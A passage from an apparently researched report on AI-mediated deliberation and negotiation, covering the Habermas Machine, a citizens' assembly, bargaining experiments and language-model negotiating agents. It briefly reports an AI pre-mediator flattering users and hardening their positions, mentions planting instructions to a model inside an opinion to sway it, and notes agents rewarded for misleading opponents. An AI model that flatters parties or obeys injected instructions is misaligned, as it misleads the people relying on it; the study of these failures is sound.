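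Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's judgments. After the researchers corrected for length, people still endorsed them more strongly. A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view.

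This is a modest lead over amateurs. A professional would also have asked questions and brought people together, which the task did not allow. Tessler and colleagues see speed and scale as the main advantage, because the machine takes seconds to do what takes a person several minutes.

For rivals, the results on fairness matter more than the 56%, and they are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the AI statements as more "unbiased", which seems to rest on the outside raters' judgment that these statements sounded less like one writer's personal opinion. The same raters' judgments showed no significant difference between the machine and the human writers in whether a statement summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

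The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which the machine wrote some of the later statements without seeing the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher than those that didn't.

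### Whether the groups became less divided

Members also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a group, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person moving from the minority to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so these gains are equivalent to one such move in roughly every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

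Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a shift towards the group in 30%.

A control experiment tested whether reading other people's opinions was enough to cause the shift. In it, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the statement mattered. But the control group did not hold a conversation, so the experiments do not show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would.

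The experiments also don't show how much of the effect depends on AI. In the contest with human writers, groups converged about as much in the rounds the human mediator won as in those the AI won. Tessler and colleagues suggest that hearing people privately and then giving them a common proposal may bring them together, whoever writes the proposal.

### What happened to minority views

A mediator could raise agreement just by writing down what the majority thinks. To check whether this had happened, the researchers used a model that turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and measured where every opinion and statement fell along it. If the majority's opinions averaged 1 on this line and the minority's averaged 0, the minority's weight in a statement at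 0.71 would be 0.29.

Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, presumably because the members who disliked the first statement had the most to criticize. The measure is fairly rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how people had rated their own position.

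People's views still drifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from a website where people do paid online tasks. For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which organizes citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

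| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not move. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on the other two questions, the retirement age and the value of the internet, also showed no common shift.

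The marginal results deserve caution because, if nothing had changed and the nine tests were independent, there would be a better than one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance. The assembly also had no comparison group, so some people might have changed their minds just from thinking about prisons for 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that the model's own slant had swayed people and found none. Brexit is probably the closest of the nine issues to a dispute between established camps.

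### What critics object to

Several critics think that DeepMind has misunderstood what deliberation is for. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) questions whether a consensus generator respects people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument that a system optimized for agreement may conflict with the free exchange of reasons Habermas valued, since he did not hold that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) adds that the machine keeps all participation private and reduces people to writing and scoring opinions. It also points out that a language model and the designers controlled the agenda, because the model generated the questions and the designers removed the ones they thought risky. Oleart and Palomo Hernández's *Why AI Technosolutionism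 Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) extends this criticism into a political argument against treating such problems as technical.

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, objects that the participants never dealt with one another. The researchers measured agreement but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand their opponents. Sætra also worries that people who consider a machine neutral will examine its statements less critically. Zaghouani concludes from the critics' objections that endorsement alone is an inadequate measure, because people should also be able to trace how the machine used their words and to contest it. He proposes linking each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it, and testing each link by deleting the opinion and regenerating the clause.

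In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers take up some of these points and respond to Sætra by name, though not to Volpe. They define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could therefore include both points of agreement and points of disagreement, and so set the agenda for a later negotiation. The machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticize, revise or reject. The developers report that participants felt they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt pressed into a view.

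They concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that resolving a conflict may depend on both. They say it is an open empirical question whether an agreement lasts without trust and empathy. They would also let participants see the reward model's predictions about them and correct the mistakes. Rivals might want this too, but each should see only the predictions about itself, since predictions about the other side could reveal what that side would settle for.

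The dispute over Habermas and whether the process counts as deliberation matters less to two states that want a ceasefire than to a citizens' assembly, because the states need terms they can both live with. The complaint about endorsement is more serious for them, since a government can approve of a paragraph and still break its terms a month later. The experiments did not follow participants for that long.

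### Newer systems

One answer to Sætra is to use AI to prepare people for a conversation rather than to replace it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to one of three seven-minute preparations. Some participants were asked by a chatbot what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others worked through similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. Each group then discussed a public policy in a text chat with no mediator.

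The groups that had talked to the chatbot held better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. Their members also reported more empathy for people who disagreed. The effect came from groups with members on both sides of the question, which is encouraging for mediation between rivals. But it is small to moderate, and the language model that had served as the chatbot also scored the discussions, so it might have favoured habits of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found them consistent.

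*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) reports a pilot in which general-purpose chat models wrote consensus proposals. Participants accepted or rejected a proposal, and the model chose a strategy for revising it, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or suggesting a compromise. ChatGPT 4.0 needed fewer revisions than two competing models. The main measure was how closely the final proposal resembled the participants' first opinions. This is weak evidence of whether they were satisfied, since a good compromise may not resemble anyone's first opinion.

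The study that came closest to testing real rivals involved Israelis and Palestinians. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. They wrote short, anonymous statements in their own languages and voted on a sample of each other's. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest and picked out statements with support on every side. A GPT-4 model condensed these into polished versions, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Human experts reviewed the results, and the participants took a final vote.

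Konya and colleagues ranked statements mainly by their support on whichever side liked them least. In an election like the Habermas Machine's, the larger side of this group could have outvoted the smaller. Suppose one side has 60 people and the other 40. A statement supported by everyone on the larger side and 40% of the smaller side has 76% support overall. Another, supported by 72% of one side and 70% of the other, has only 71%. A simple vote favours the first, but this rule favours the second, scoring it at 70 and the first at 40. The rule would also work for two parties with one vote each, where an election would end in a tie whenever they disagreed.

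The process produced ten statements, five to world leaders and five to residents of the region, and each won at least 84% support on every side. Each side would want to be sure the other could not tilt the result, so the organizers had a panel with representatives from all sides review the questions until it found them acceptable. This was a small step toward joint vetting. But the project had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much the AI contributed. The participants also already worked for peace, and they could not commit a government or an armed group to anything.

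*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes people from the discussion almost entirely. Each user has an AI agent, much like the delegates in Forethought's proposal. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins discussions on its own schedule. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the agents' statements. The Schulze method then picks a winner from these rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check one of its actions. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

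The agents did not represent people very distinctly. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, but there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion, so users rarely noticed or rarely cared. A company or a government would presumably supervise its agent more closely, but the same drift towards a model's default view could harm it more.

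Low and colleagues also found that statements with broad appeal tended to be vague. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's method represented the agents best but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily someone could act on the result. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about how well its statements represented the agents. One judge rated them as more representative than a plain summary in only 26% of cases, while the other did so in 87%, not far below its 93% for Habermolt's method. If the first judge is right, a mediator that seeks endorsement may lead rivals towards general principles and away from dates, quantities and inspections. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could prompt the Habermas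 Machine to highlight disagreements instead, which might at least show rivals the differences that vague wording obscures.

### Why rivals are a different case

Almost everyone in these studies had little to lose. The British participants were paid whatever their group's statement said, and it had no effect on policies such as the voting age or taxes. They had no minimum acceptable deal to hide and no reason to misrepresent their views. DeepMind designed and ran the procedure and screened the questions, and participants did not inspect the system or choose it over another. The results therefore cannot show whether rivals would agree to use such a system or whether it would keep their information confidential. Surveys offer some evidence on the first question.

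In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions, and that people who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. Critiques in the experiments shifted the statements towards the minority, which suggests that a party could attack a first draft it liked in order to get a more favourable second one. A cruder method is to plant instructions to the model inside an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested this, as a later section describes. In the game theory of the previous section, the mediator keeps people honest by sometimes walking away. The Habermas Machine has no such penalty, but this did not matter in the experiments because its British users had nothing to gain from lying.

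The two firms with the printing press would need some reason to be frank. If both bluffed, the mediator would have only their accounts to go on and might well propose June delivery. Both firms would endorse that, and the session would count as a success by the measures in these experiments, even though the firms had missed the better deal of March delivery.

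## Experiments with mediators in disputes and bargaining

Economists can give people a reason to lie by paying them according to the deals they get. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) used this method to test the confidential mediator from the section on game theory. The 144 participants, mostly Columbia and Barnard students, played a game in which a weak side could profit by claiming to be strong. Three papers from 2026 tested language models with people who had much less to gain from deceit, with more encouraging results.

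### A mediator whose rules everyone could read

Two players divided 100 points, as in the earlier example. If they ended up in conflict, 30 points were destroyed. A strong player then took the remaining 70 from a weak one, while evenly matched players got 35 each. In half the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong, as before, and a computer mediated using the theoretically best rule. The computer sometimes proposed an even split when only one player claimed to be strong, and it withdrew half the time when both did.

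Casella and colleagues explained this rule to the players and kept it on a screen in the room while they played. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a mediator that rivals have examined together, because the players knew exactly what the program would do with anything they told it.

Each session lasted about 90 minutes and involved 12 people, who earned $28 on average. They played 20 rounds with the computer mediator and 20 rounds of direct talks, each against a random, anonymous opponent. In direct talks, each player told the other "strong" or "weak" or stayed silent, then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. With the computer, players sent the same messages in confidence, then accepted or rejected its proposal. In a third version, players took turns as the mediator and could propose whatever they liked.

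The other sessions lowered the chance of being strong to one in three. Most opponents are then weak, which makes a false claim of strength more tempting, so the best program has to withdraw more often. It withdraws a quarter of the time when one player claims to be strong and every time when both do.

| Form of talks | Weak players who admitted it (even chance of strength) | Peace | Weak players who admitted it (one-in-three chance) | Peace |
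|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made people more candid, as the theory predicts. Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong players were fairly honest in every form of talks. But the computer did not make peace more common. Peace was slightly less common with the computer than with direct talks, though the difference was not statistically significant.

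This result fell far short of what theory predicted. In theory, open talks can achieve peace 80% of the time in the even-chance game, but only with a public lottery, which these players did not have. Without one, the patterns of play that Casella and colleagues thought plausible lead to peace about 59% of the time, so the computer should have added nearly 30 percentage points.

The human mediators did worst. They earned 60 points for a proposal that both players accepted, 40 for withdrawing and 20 for a proposal that either player rejected. After two claims of strength in the even-chance game, they withdrew only 36% of the time, whereas the program withdrew half the time. In the theory, such reluctance to withdraw is a problem. However, these mediators were also beginners, and the players could not know what rule each mediator followed.

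### Why a little lying does so much damage

Given how often players were honest in the even-chance sessions, the computer would have withdrawn from about 20% of disputes instead of 12.5%. Players would still have settled 80% of disputes peacefully if they had accepted every proposal. But strong players who had honestly reported their strength rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer offered them.

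Strong players had a good reason to refuse an even split. When everyone is honest, fighting and accepting are both worth exactly 50 points to them. If 10% of weak players claim to be strong, an even split is slightly more likely to mean a weak opponent, and the average from fighting rises to 50.3. This tiny advantage grows with every strong player who refuses, because accepting makes a difference only if the opponent accepts too. Weak opponents always should, but strong ones have begun to refuse, so the even splits that take effect are increasingly with weak opponents, from whom a strong player could have taken 70 by fighting. Once all strong players refuse, the probability of peace is 53%.

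Casella and colleagues prove that this happens throughout the range in which the confidential mediator is supposed to beat open talks. If any players lie, strong players do best to reject every even split. Even if everyone is honest, a strong player who expects other strong players to reject even splits should reject them too.

In the laboratory, the strong players were more peaceable than this. Given how everyone else behaved in the even-chance sessions, an honest strong player offered an even split would have averaged about 51 points by fighting and 47 by accepting, yet nearly two-thirds accepted. Casella and colleagues found little evidence that these players were simply cautious. Players who made timid demands when weak were, if anything, less likely to accept an even split when strong. A simpler explanation is that mistakes barely reduced a player's earnings. When they were strong, 93%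 of players lost less than 5% of what they could have earned by playing perfectly against the others. When they were weak, 64% did, compared with 11% of simulated players who chose at random. So the players were not confused, but errors that made little difference to each player's earnings together produced a great deal of conflict.

A language model could explain such a rule better than a table of probabilities, and answer questions about it. In this game, though, an honest explanation would have included the advice to refuse an even split. Governments would also have analysts to work out the advantage of refusing, so they might refuse more often than students do.

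Casella and colleagues suggest a program that makes honesty and acceptance clearly better for players, rather than only as good as the alternatives. One candidate reveals both reports and in theory achieves peace 80% of the time in the even-chance game. A strong player who received an even split would know that the opponent had also claimed to be strong. If strong players were honest and accepted these splits, accepting would remain their better choice until three-quarters of weak players lied. Nobody tested this version in the even-chance sessions. The program in the one-in-three sessions also revealed the opponent's report, but it achieved peace in only 46% of rounds, instead of the predicted 78%. About a third of strong players there did not report their strength, and they usually rejected the even split that often followed. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets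 70 from a weak one by agreement or by force, but their weak opponents lost 30 points each time. Casella and colleagues suspect that some players wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight, rather than leave it to the computer.

The experiment also weakens the argument that confidential mediation discourages arming. Meirowitz and colleagues derived that result by assuming that the same kind of program works perfectly, and Casella and colleagues advise caution about it. They knew of only one other laboratory test of a mediation scheme from game theory, by Blume, Lai and Lim. In that experiment, only one side had a secret, and mediation made people more truthful and moderately better off.

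### Waiting until the deal is done

Another way to encourage candour is to ask for it after the parties have reached a deal. Raiffa proposed this in 1985 under the name post-settlement settlement. After an ordinary negotiation, a neutral third party interviews each side in private and proposes a new deal, which replaces the original only if both prefer it. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes it more simply as a pause before the parties carry out their agreement, in which they ask whether they could improve it.

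Suppose the printing firm and the publisher have signed a contract for June delivery at £85,000, which leaves each of them £5,000 better off. Before signing, a buyer who mentioned its spring order risked being charged £109,000. Now the seller cannot withdraw the June contract, so the buyer is sure of its £5,000 gain whatever it reveals. A mediator who learned of the spring order and the rented press could propose March delivery at any price between £90,000 and £105,000, and neither firm would be worse off than under the June contract.

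Firms have less to lose from candour this way, but they now have another £15,000 to divide, and a seller who exaggerated the rental cost could still get more of it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, acknowledge that a pessimist would see only a second negotiation in which both sides have better fallbacks, but argue that a secret often loses its value as leverage once the price is fixed. The best direct evidence they cite is a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang, in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest to supply, revealing it before the auction could start a price war, while revealing it afterwards let the winner keep the savings. Suppliers recommended that location 42% of the time before the auction and 94% of the time afterwards.

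Earlier software had little success in improving deals that negotiators had already reached. In one study of the website INSPIRE, 163 pairs made inefficient deals, but only 52 entered the phase for improving them, and 21 of those reached a better one. Yang and Nyarko think the design partly explains this. The program calculated its improved packages from preferences that users had entered before negotiating and could not revise. Pairs also had to start bargaining again to adopt a package, which people in a similar earlier study had found unpleasant.

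Yang and Nyarko used a conversation instead of a calculation. They recruited 344 Americans online and had them negotiate in pairs over a fictional web domain. One person played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. Each earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final agreement was for that person.

Half of the design was an ordinary negotiation. In the other half, after a pair had agreed, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had access to the deal and the negotiation, but not to either person's confidential instructions unless that person chose to share them. A second instance of the model then used both interviews to write a new proposal.

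Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, only one did in nine pairs, and neither did in one pair. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 among pairs without the AI, which is a moderate difference. People in pairs with the AI also rated the agreement as fairer and thought the other side was more satisfied.

The AI proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Every proposal included terms besides the price, while only 16% of these pairs had entered any in the box for further terms. Most of the added terms covered when and how the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer, and who would cover the fees.

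A lawyer would want most of these additions in a contract, and two strangers chatting online could easily forget them. They are useful, but they are also an easy form of joint gain because they require little of either side. The sale of the printing press is harder because the firms can share the gain only if the price changes. If the mediator proposed March delivery and left the price at £85,000, the seller would make nothing and refuse. This experiment provides very little evidence about whether people will accept a price change.

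Yang and Nyarko infer from the high acceptance rate that the AI routinely found deals that made at least one side better off and neither worse off. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not calculate what each agreement was worth to each person. They also told participants in the instructions that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that the bonus depended on other terms as well as price, so some might have accepted a longer contract because they expected it to pay more. The comparison group had no interview, and Yang and Nyarko concede that the extra attention alone could have raised satisfaction. The AI may also have been guessing, since public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people whose view on it was clear enough to code plainly wanted it.

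The method also depends on the first deal being secure. A court would enforce the contract between the two firms, but an armed group that admitted after a ceasefire that it was running out of ammunition would have no such protection. If the admission leaked, the other side could resume the war. Rivals of that kind would need a way to make the first agreement hold before they could safely tell a mediator how to improve it.

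### Mediating an angry dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used a more hostile case than the web domain sale, in which the buyer and seller had no quarrel. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other, and they are arguing about a refund, the two reviews and who should apologize.

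The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers stay calm in this scenario and the researchers wanted disputes that needed mediation. Sellers divided 100 points among their goals at the start and could earn up to $3 extra by achieving those they had rated highly. The researchers randomly assigned each seller an AI mediator, a human mediator recruited from the same website as the sellers, or no mediator.

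The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, a small, fast model rated the need to intervene on a scale from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message to both sides. The human mediators read almost the same instructions as the AI, which told them to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible and to step in when the argument became heated or stuck.

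The parties had room to trade. The AI buyer valued a full refund at 57 points and keeping its own review at 14. On average, sellers valued avoiding a refund at 39 points and having the buyer's review removed at 30. If the seller refuses a refund and the review stays up, the two sides get a combined 53 points from these two issues. If the seller pays a full refund and the buyer removes the review, they get 87. The average seller loses 9 points in that exchange, but an apology from the buyer, worth 15 points to the average seller, would more than make up for it.

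The AI mediator proposed exchanges of this kind at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise. The AI proposed, for example, that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay for the shipping, and that both sides update their reviews.

The AI mediator did not clearly produce more settlements. The parties failed to agree in 26 of 55 disputes with the AI mediator (47%), 32 of 59 with no mediator (54%) and 29 of 50 with a human one (58%). Differences of this size could easily be chance. But with so few disputes, the experiment would probably have missed any real difference much smaller than 25 percentage points, so it cannot rule out a useful effect.

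The evidence on joint gains is suggestive. When the two sides' priorities differed more, sellers got significantly better results with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined points followed the same pattern, but the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The clearest benefit was a drop in negative emotion. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened. Hale and Gratch compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ratings and found moderate agreement on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but almost none on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result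 is therefore fairly good evidence that the AI made sellers less angry, but much weaker evidence that it reduced their sadness or fear.

The human mediators were crowd workers with a page of instructions, and professionals might have done much better. The buyer was also a language model, which may have been easier for the AI mediator to win over than an angry person would be. A more important limitation for rivals is that the researchers showed both kinds of mediator each side's ratings. The AI used this private information well, but neither kind of mediator had to persuade anyone to reveal a priority, and no one could mislead them about one.

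### Preparing each side alone

Human mediators often try to learn a party's priorities before the talks begin. But in a survey of more than 1,000 mediators by Wissler and Hinshaw, 34% had no substantive conversation before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus built the system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* to fill this gap. One language model talks to the party, another estimates the party's priorities and mood, and a third checks every message before it goes out. A fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the session.

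Bergen and Kraus asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professional. Confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone also rose by similar amounts. Students' confidence in their own negotiating rose significantly only with the professional, while their sense that they could stay true to their principles rose significantly only with the AI. Neither made them feel more ready to understand the other side.

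The AI estimated people's preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 against their 0.95. This accuracy helps a mediator find trades, but it also means whoever controls such a system could learn a lot about a negotiator from ten minutes of conversation.

The AI also flattered people, affirming what they had said in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the professionals. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points lower. Bergen and Kraus read these changes as a sign that the AI had hardened people's positions and the professionals had softened them.

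Such flattery could do real harm in confidential caucuses. A mediator that privately told each side how reasonable it was being would push the two apart, and neither would see the other's conversation. Swapping the parties' names, the obvious test for bias, would not reveal the problem, because the mediator would flatter both sides equally.

Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI challenged vague answers and asked people how the roommates might see things. They also told the checking model to be stricter, and its rejection rate rose from 2.6% of messages to 22.2%. In a second experiment with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 17% of the total. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but the increase in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer statistically significant. People may trust a mediator less when it questions them, but the group was too small to tell.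 The results for the new version do not cover whether people's positions softened, which was the reason for changing it.

These were short conversations about an imaginary household, and nobody went on to negotiate. The AI also had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. Rivals who had vetted a mediator would know it was a machine, so the trust scores may not reflect how much they would trust it.

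### How much a lie could earn

In the three studies with language models, people had little to gain by deceiving the mediator. Hale and Gratch's mediators already had both sides' ratings. Yang and Nyarko's negotiators already had a deal, and each could earn a full bonus without beating the other. The students preparing to face their roommates had no real opponent to outwit. In these conditions, the AI was good at the rest of the work, such as spotting a possible trade or remembering who should pay a transfer fee. Only Casella and colleagues set up a game in which a lie could win a larger share at the other side's expense, and in that game peace was no more common with the mediator than without it.

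The comparison can't establish that AI mediators help when interests are partly shared and fail when they are opposed, because the experiments differed in too many other ways. Casella and colleagues' computer could not ask a question, explain itself or suggest a term that was not on its list. They also judged it by a harder standard, the number of agreements, while most of the encouraging results elsewhere are people's ratings of how they felt.

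Two states close to war would most want to know whether a mediator makes agreement more likely, and none of the four studies shows that it does. Hale and Gratch found no clear increase in settlements. The AI in Yang and Nyarko's experiment entered only after a pair had already agreed, and Bergen and Kraus's study ended before any negotiation began.

Casella and colleagues' result on honesty is more useful to such states than their result on peace might suggest. Their players had money at stake and could read the rule, and many more of them told the truth to a confidential program than to their opponent, even though the program could not catch them lying. A language model that interviewed both sides might detect inconsistencies or ask for documents, which would make lying riskier. But it might also accept a fluent liar's story, and a party could rehearse its story on a copy of the model.

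## Simulated negotiations among AI agents, with and without a mediator

A party can use a language model to negotiate for it as well as to rehearse. Researchers can run thousands of negotiations between AI agents, and because they assign each side's preferences, they can calculate exactly how much value the two sides missed. Some tests from 2026 add a mediator, and in two of them the agents choose the mediator by vote.

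### How a negotiating agent works

Most negotiating agents built before the era of language models share a design that *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) divides into three parts. A bidding strategy determines what to offer, an acceptance strategy determines when to accept an offer, and an opponent model estimates what the other side wants and how it will behave. All three rely on a numerical model of the agent's own preferences.

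*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a simple agent. It scores each possible deal by adding up points for the individual terms, with a maximum of 1. Its target score falls as the deadline approaches and equals 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − t^10), where t is the fraction of the time that has passed. The target is still above 0.99 halfway through, then drops to 0.83 when 90% of the time has gone, 0.70 at 95%, and 0.5 at the deadline.

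The agent offers a random deal that scores close to the target, which makes its strategy harder to detect. When the agent receives an offer, it works out what it would propose next and accepts if the offer is better. It also estimates the opponent's preferences from how often each term appears in the opponent's offers. If the same opponent held out until the last moment in their previous negotiation, the agent concedes just as late in the next one.

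ChargingBoul came second in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which has run every year since 2010 (ANAC, 2026). Most strong entrants try to model their opponents. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that an agent that knows which deals its opponent would accept can pick the one it likes best, and one that knows the opponent's deadline can tell whether stalling will work. A party would hesitate to tell a mediator which deals it would accept or when its deadline is.

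Modelling the opponent may matter less than entrants assumed. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) reports that top agents from several years of the competition lost to a program that has no opponent model and makes only minimal concessions in reply to new offers. The program's creators concluded that the competition's scenarios might be too simple to reward more sophisticated strategies.

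Agents in the two-party contest now earn points for misleading their opponent as well as for the deal, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). A mediator that tried to learn such an agent's priorities would be dealing with software whose designers had practised hiding them.

### What language models do well and badly

Language models can bargain in prose, and the best do it well. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes. But models differ widely. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 3.7 times as much of the available gain as GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a simple program that conceded at a fixed rate.

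AI agents often fail to use what they know about the other side in a negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. These agents described those preferences accurately in their written reasoning from early on, but they did not reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Similarly, in *TERMS-Bench*, Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses about its opponents but had only middling results.

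Models also react to tone. In *TERMS-Bench*, friendly messages led them to concede too much. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions were written by competition entrants, and found that warm agents did better. This may be because their warmth led the other agents to concede more.

These failings may matter less in a mediator, which has to work out what each side values but does not have to win. A mediator that gave way to the friendlier party would still be a problem. Rivals could test for this by varying the tone of one side's messages but not the content.

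Training can remove some of the weakness. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy at low prices, which then outperformed models with about a trillion parameters. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that, in a contest among five leading models, aggressive opening offers followed by measured concessions beat a more accommodating style. A government or company could presumably train its own agent to bargain this way.

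A mediator's designers also cannot assume that agents will be honest just because honesty is in their interest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions in which lying about what the item was worth could never help a bidder. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in one trial and was usually slightly off. The inexact bids did no harm because the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. But in the game that Casella and colleagues tested, a little dishonesty gave strong players a reason to refuse every even split.

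### When one side has the better agent

In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran a parallel experiment without telling the participants. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the market had four versions. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage.

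So rivals can't judge from their satisfaction whether a process was fair. A single mediator that interviewed both sides directly would remove this inequality, which is an argument for having one. The inequality could return under a scheme like Forethought's, in which each side speaks through a delegate, because a stronger delegate might present its client's case more persuasively. A test with equally capable agents on both sides would miss this, so testers would also have to pair a strong agent with a weak one, then swap them.

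### People who want the last word

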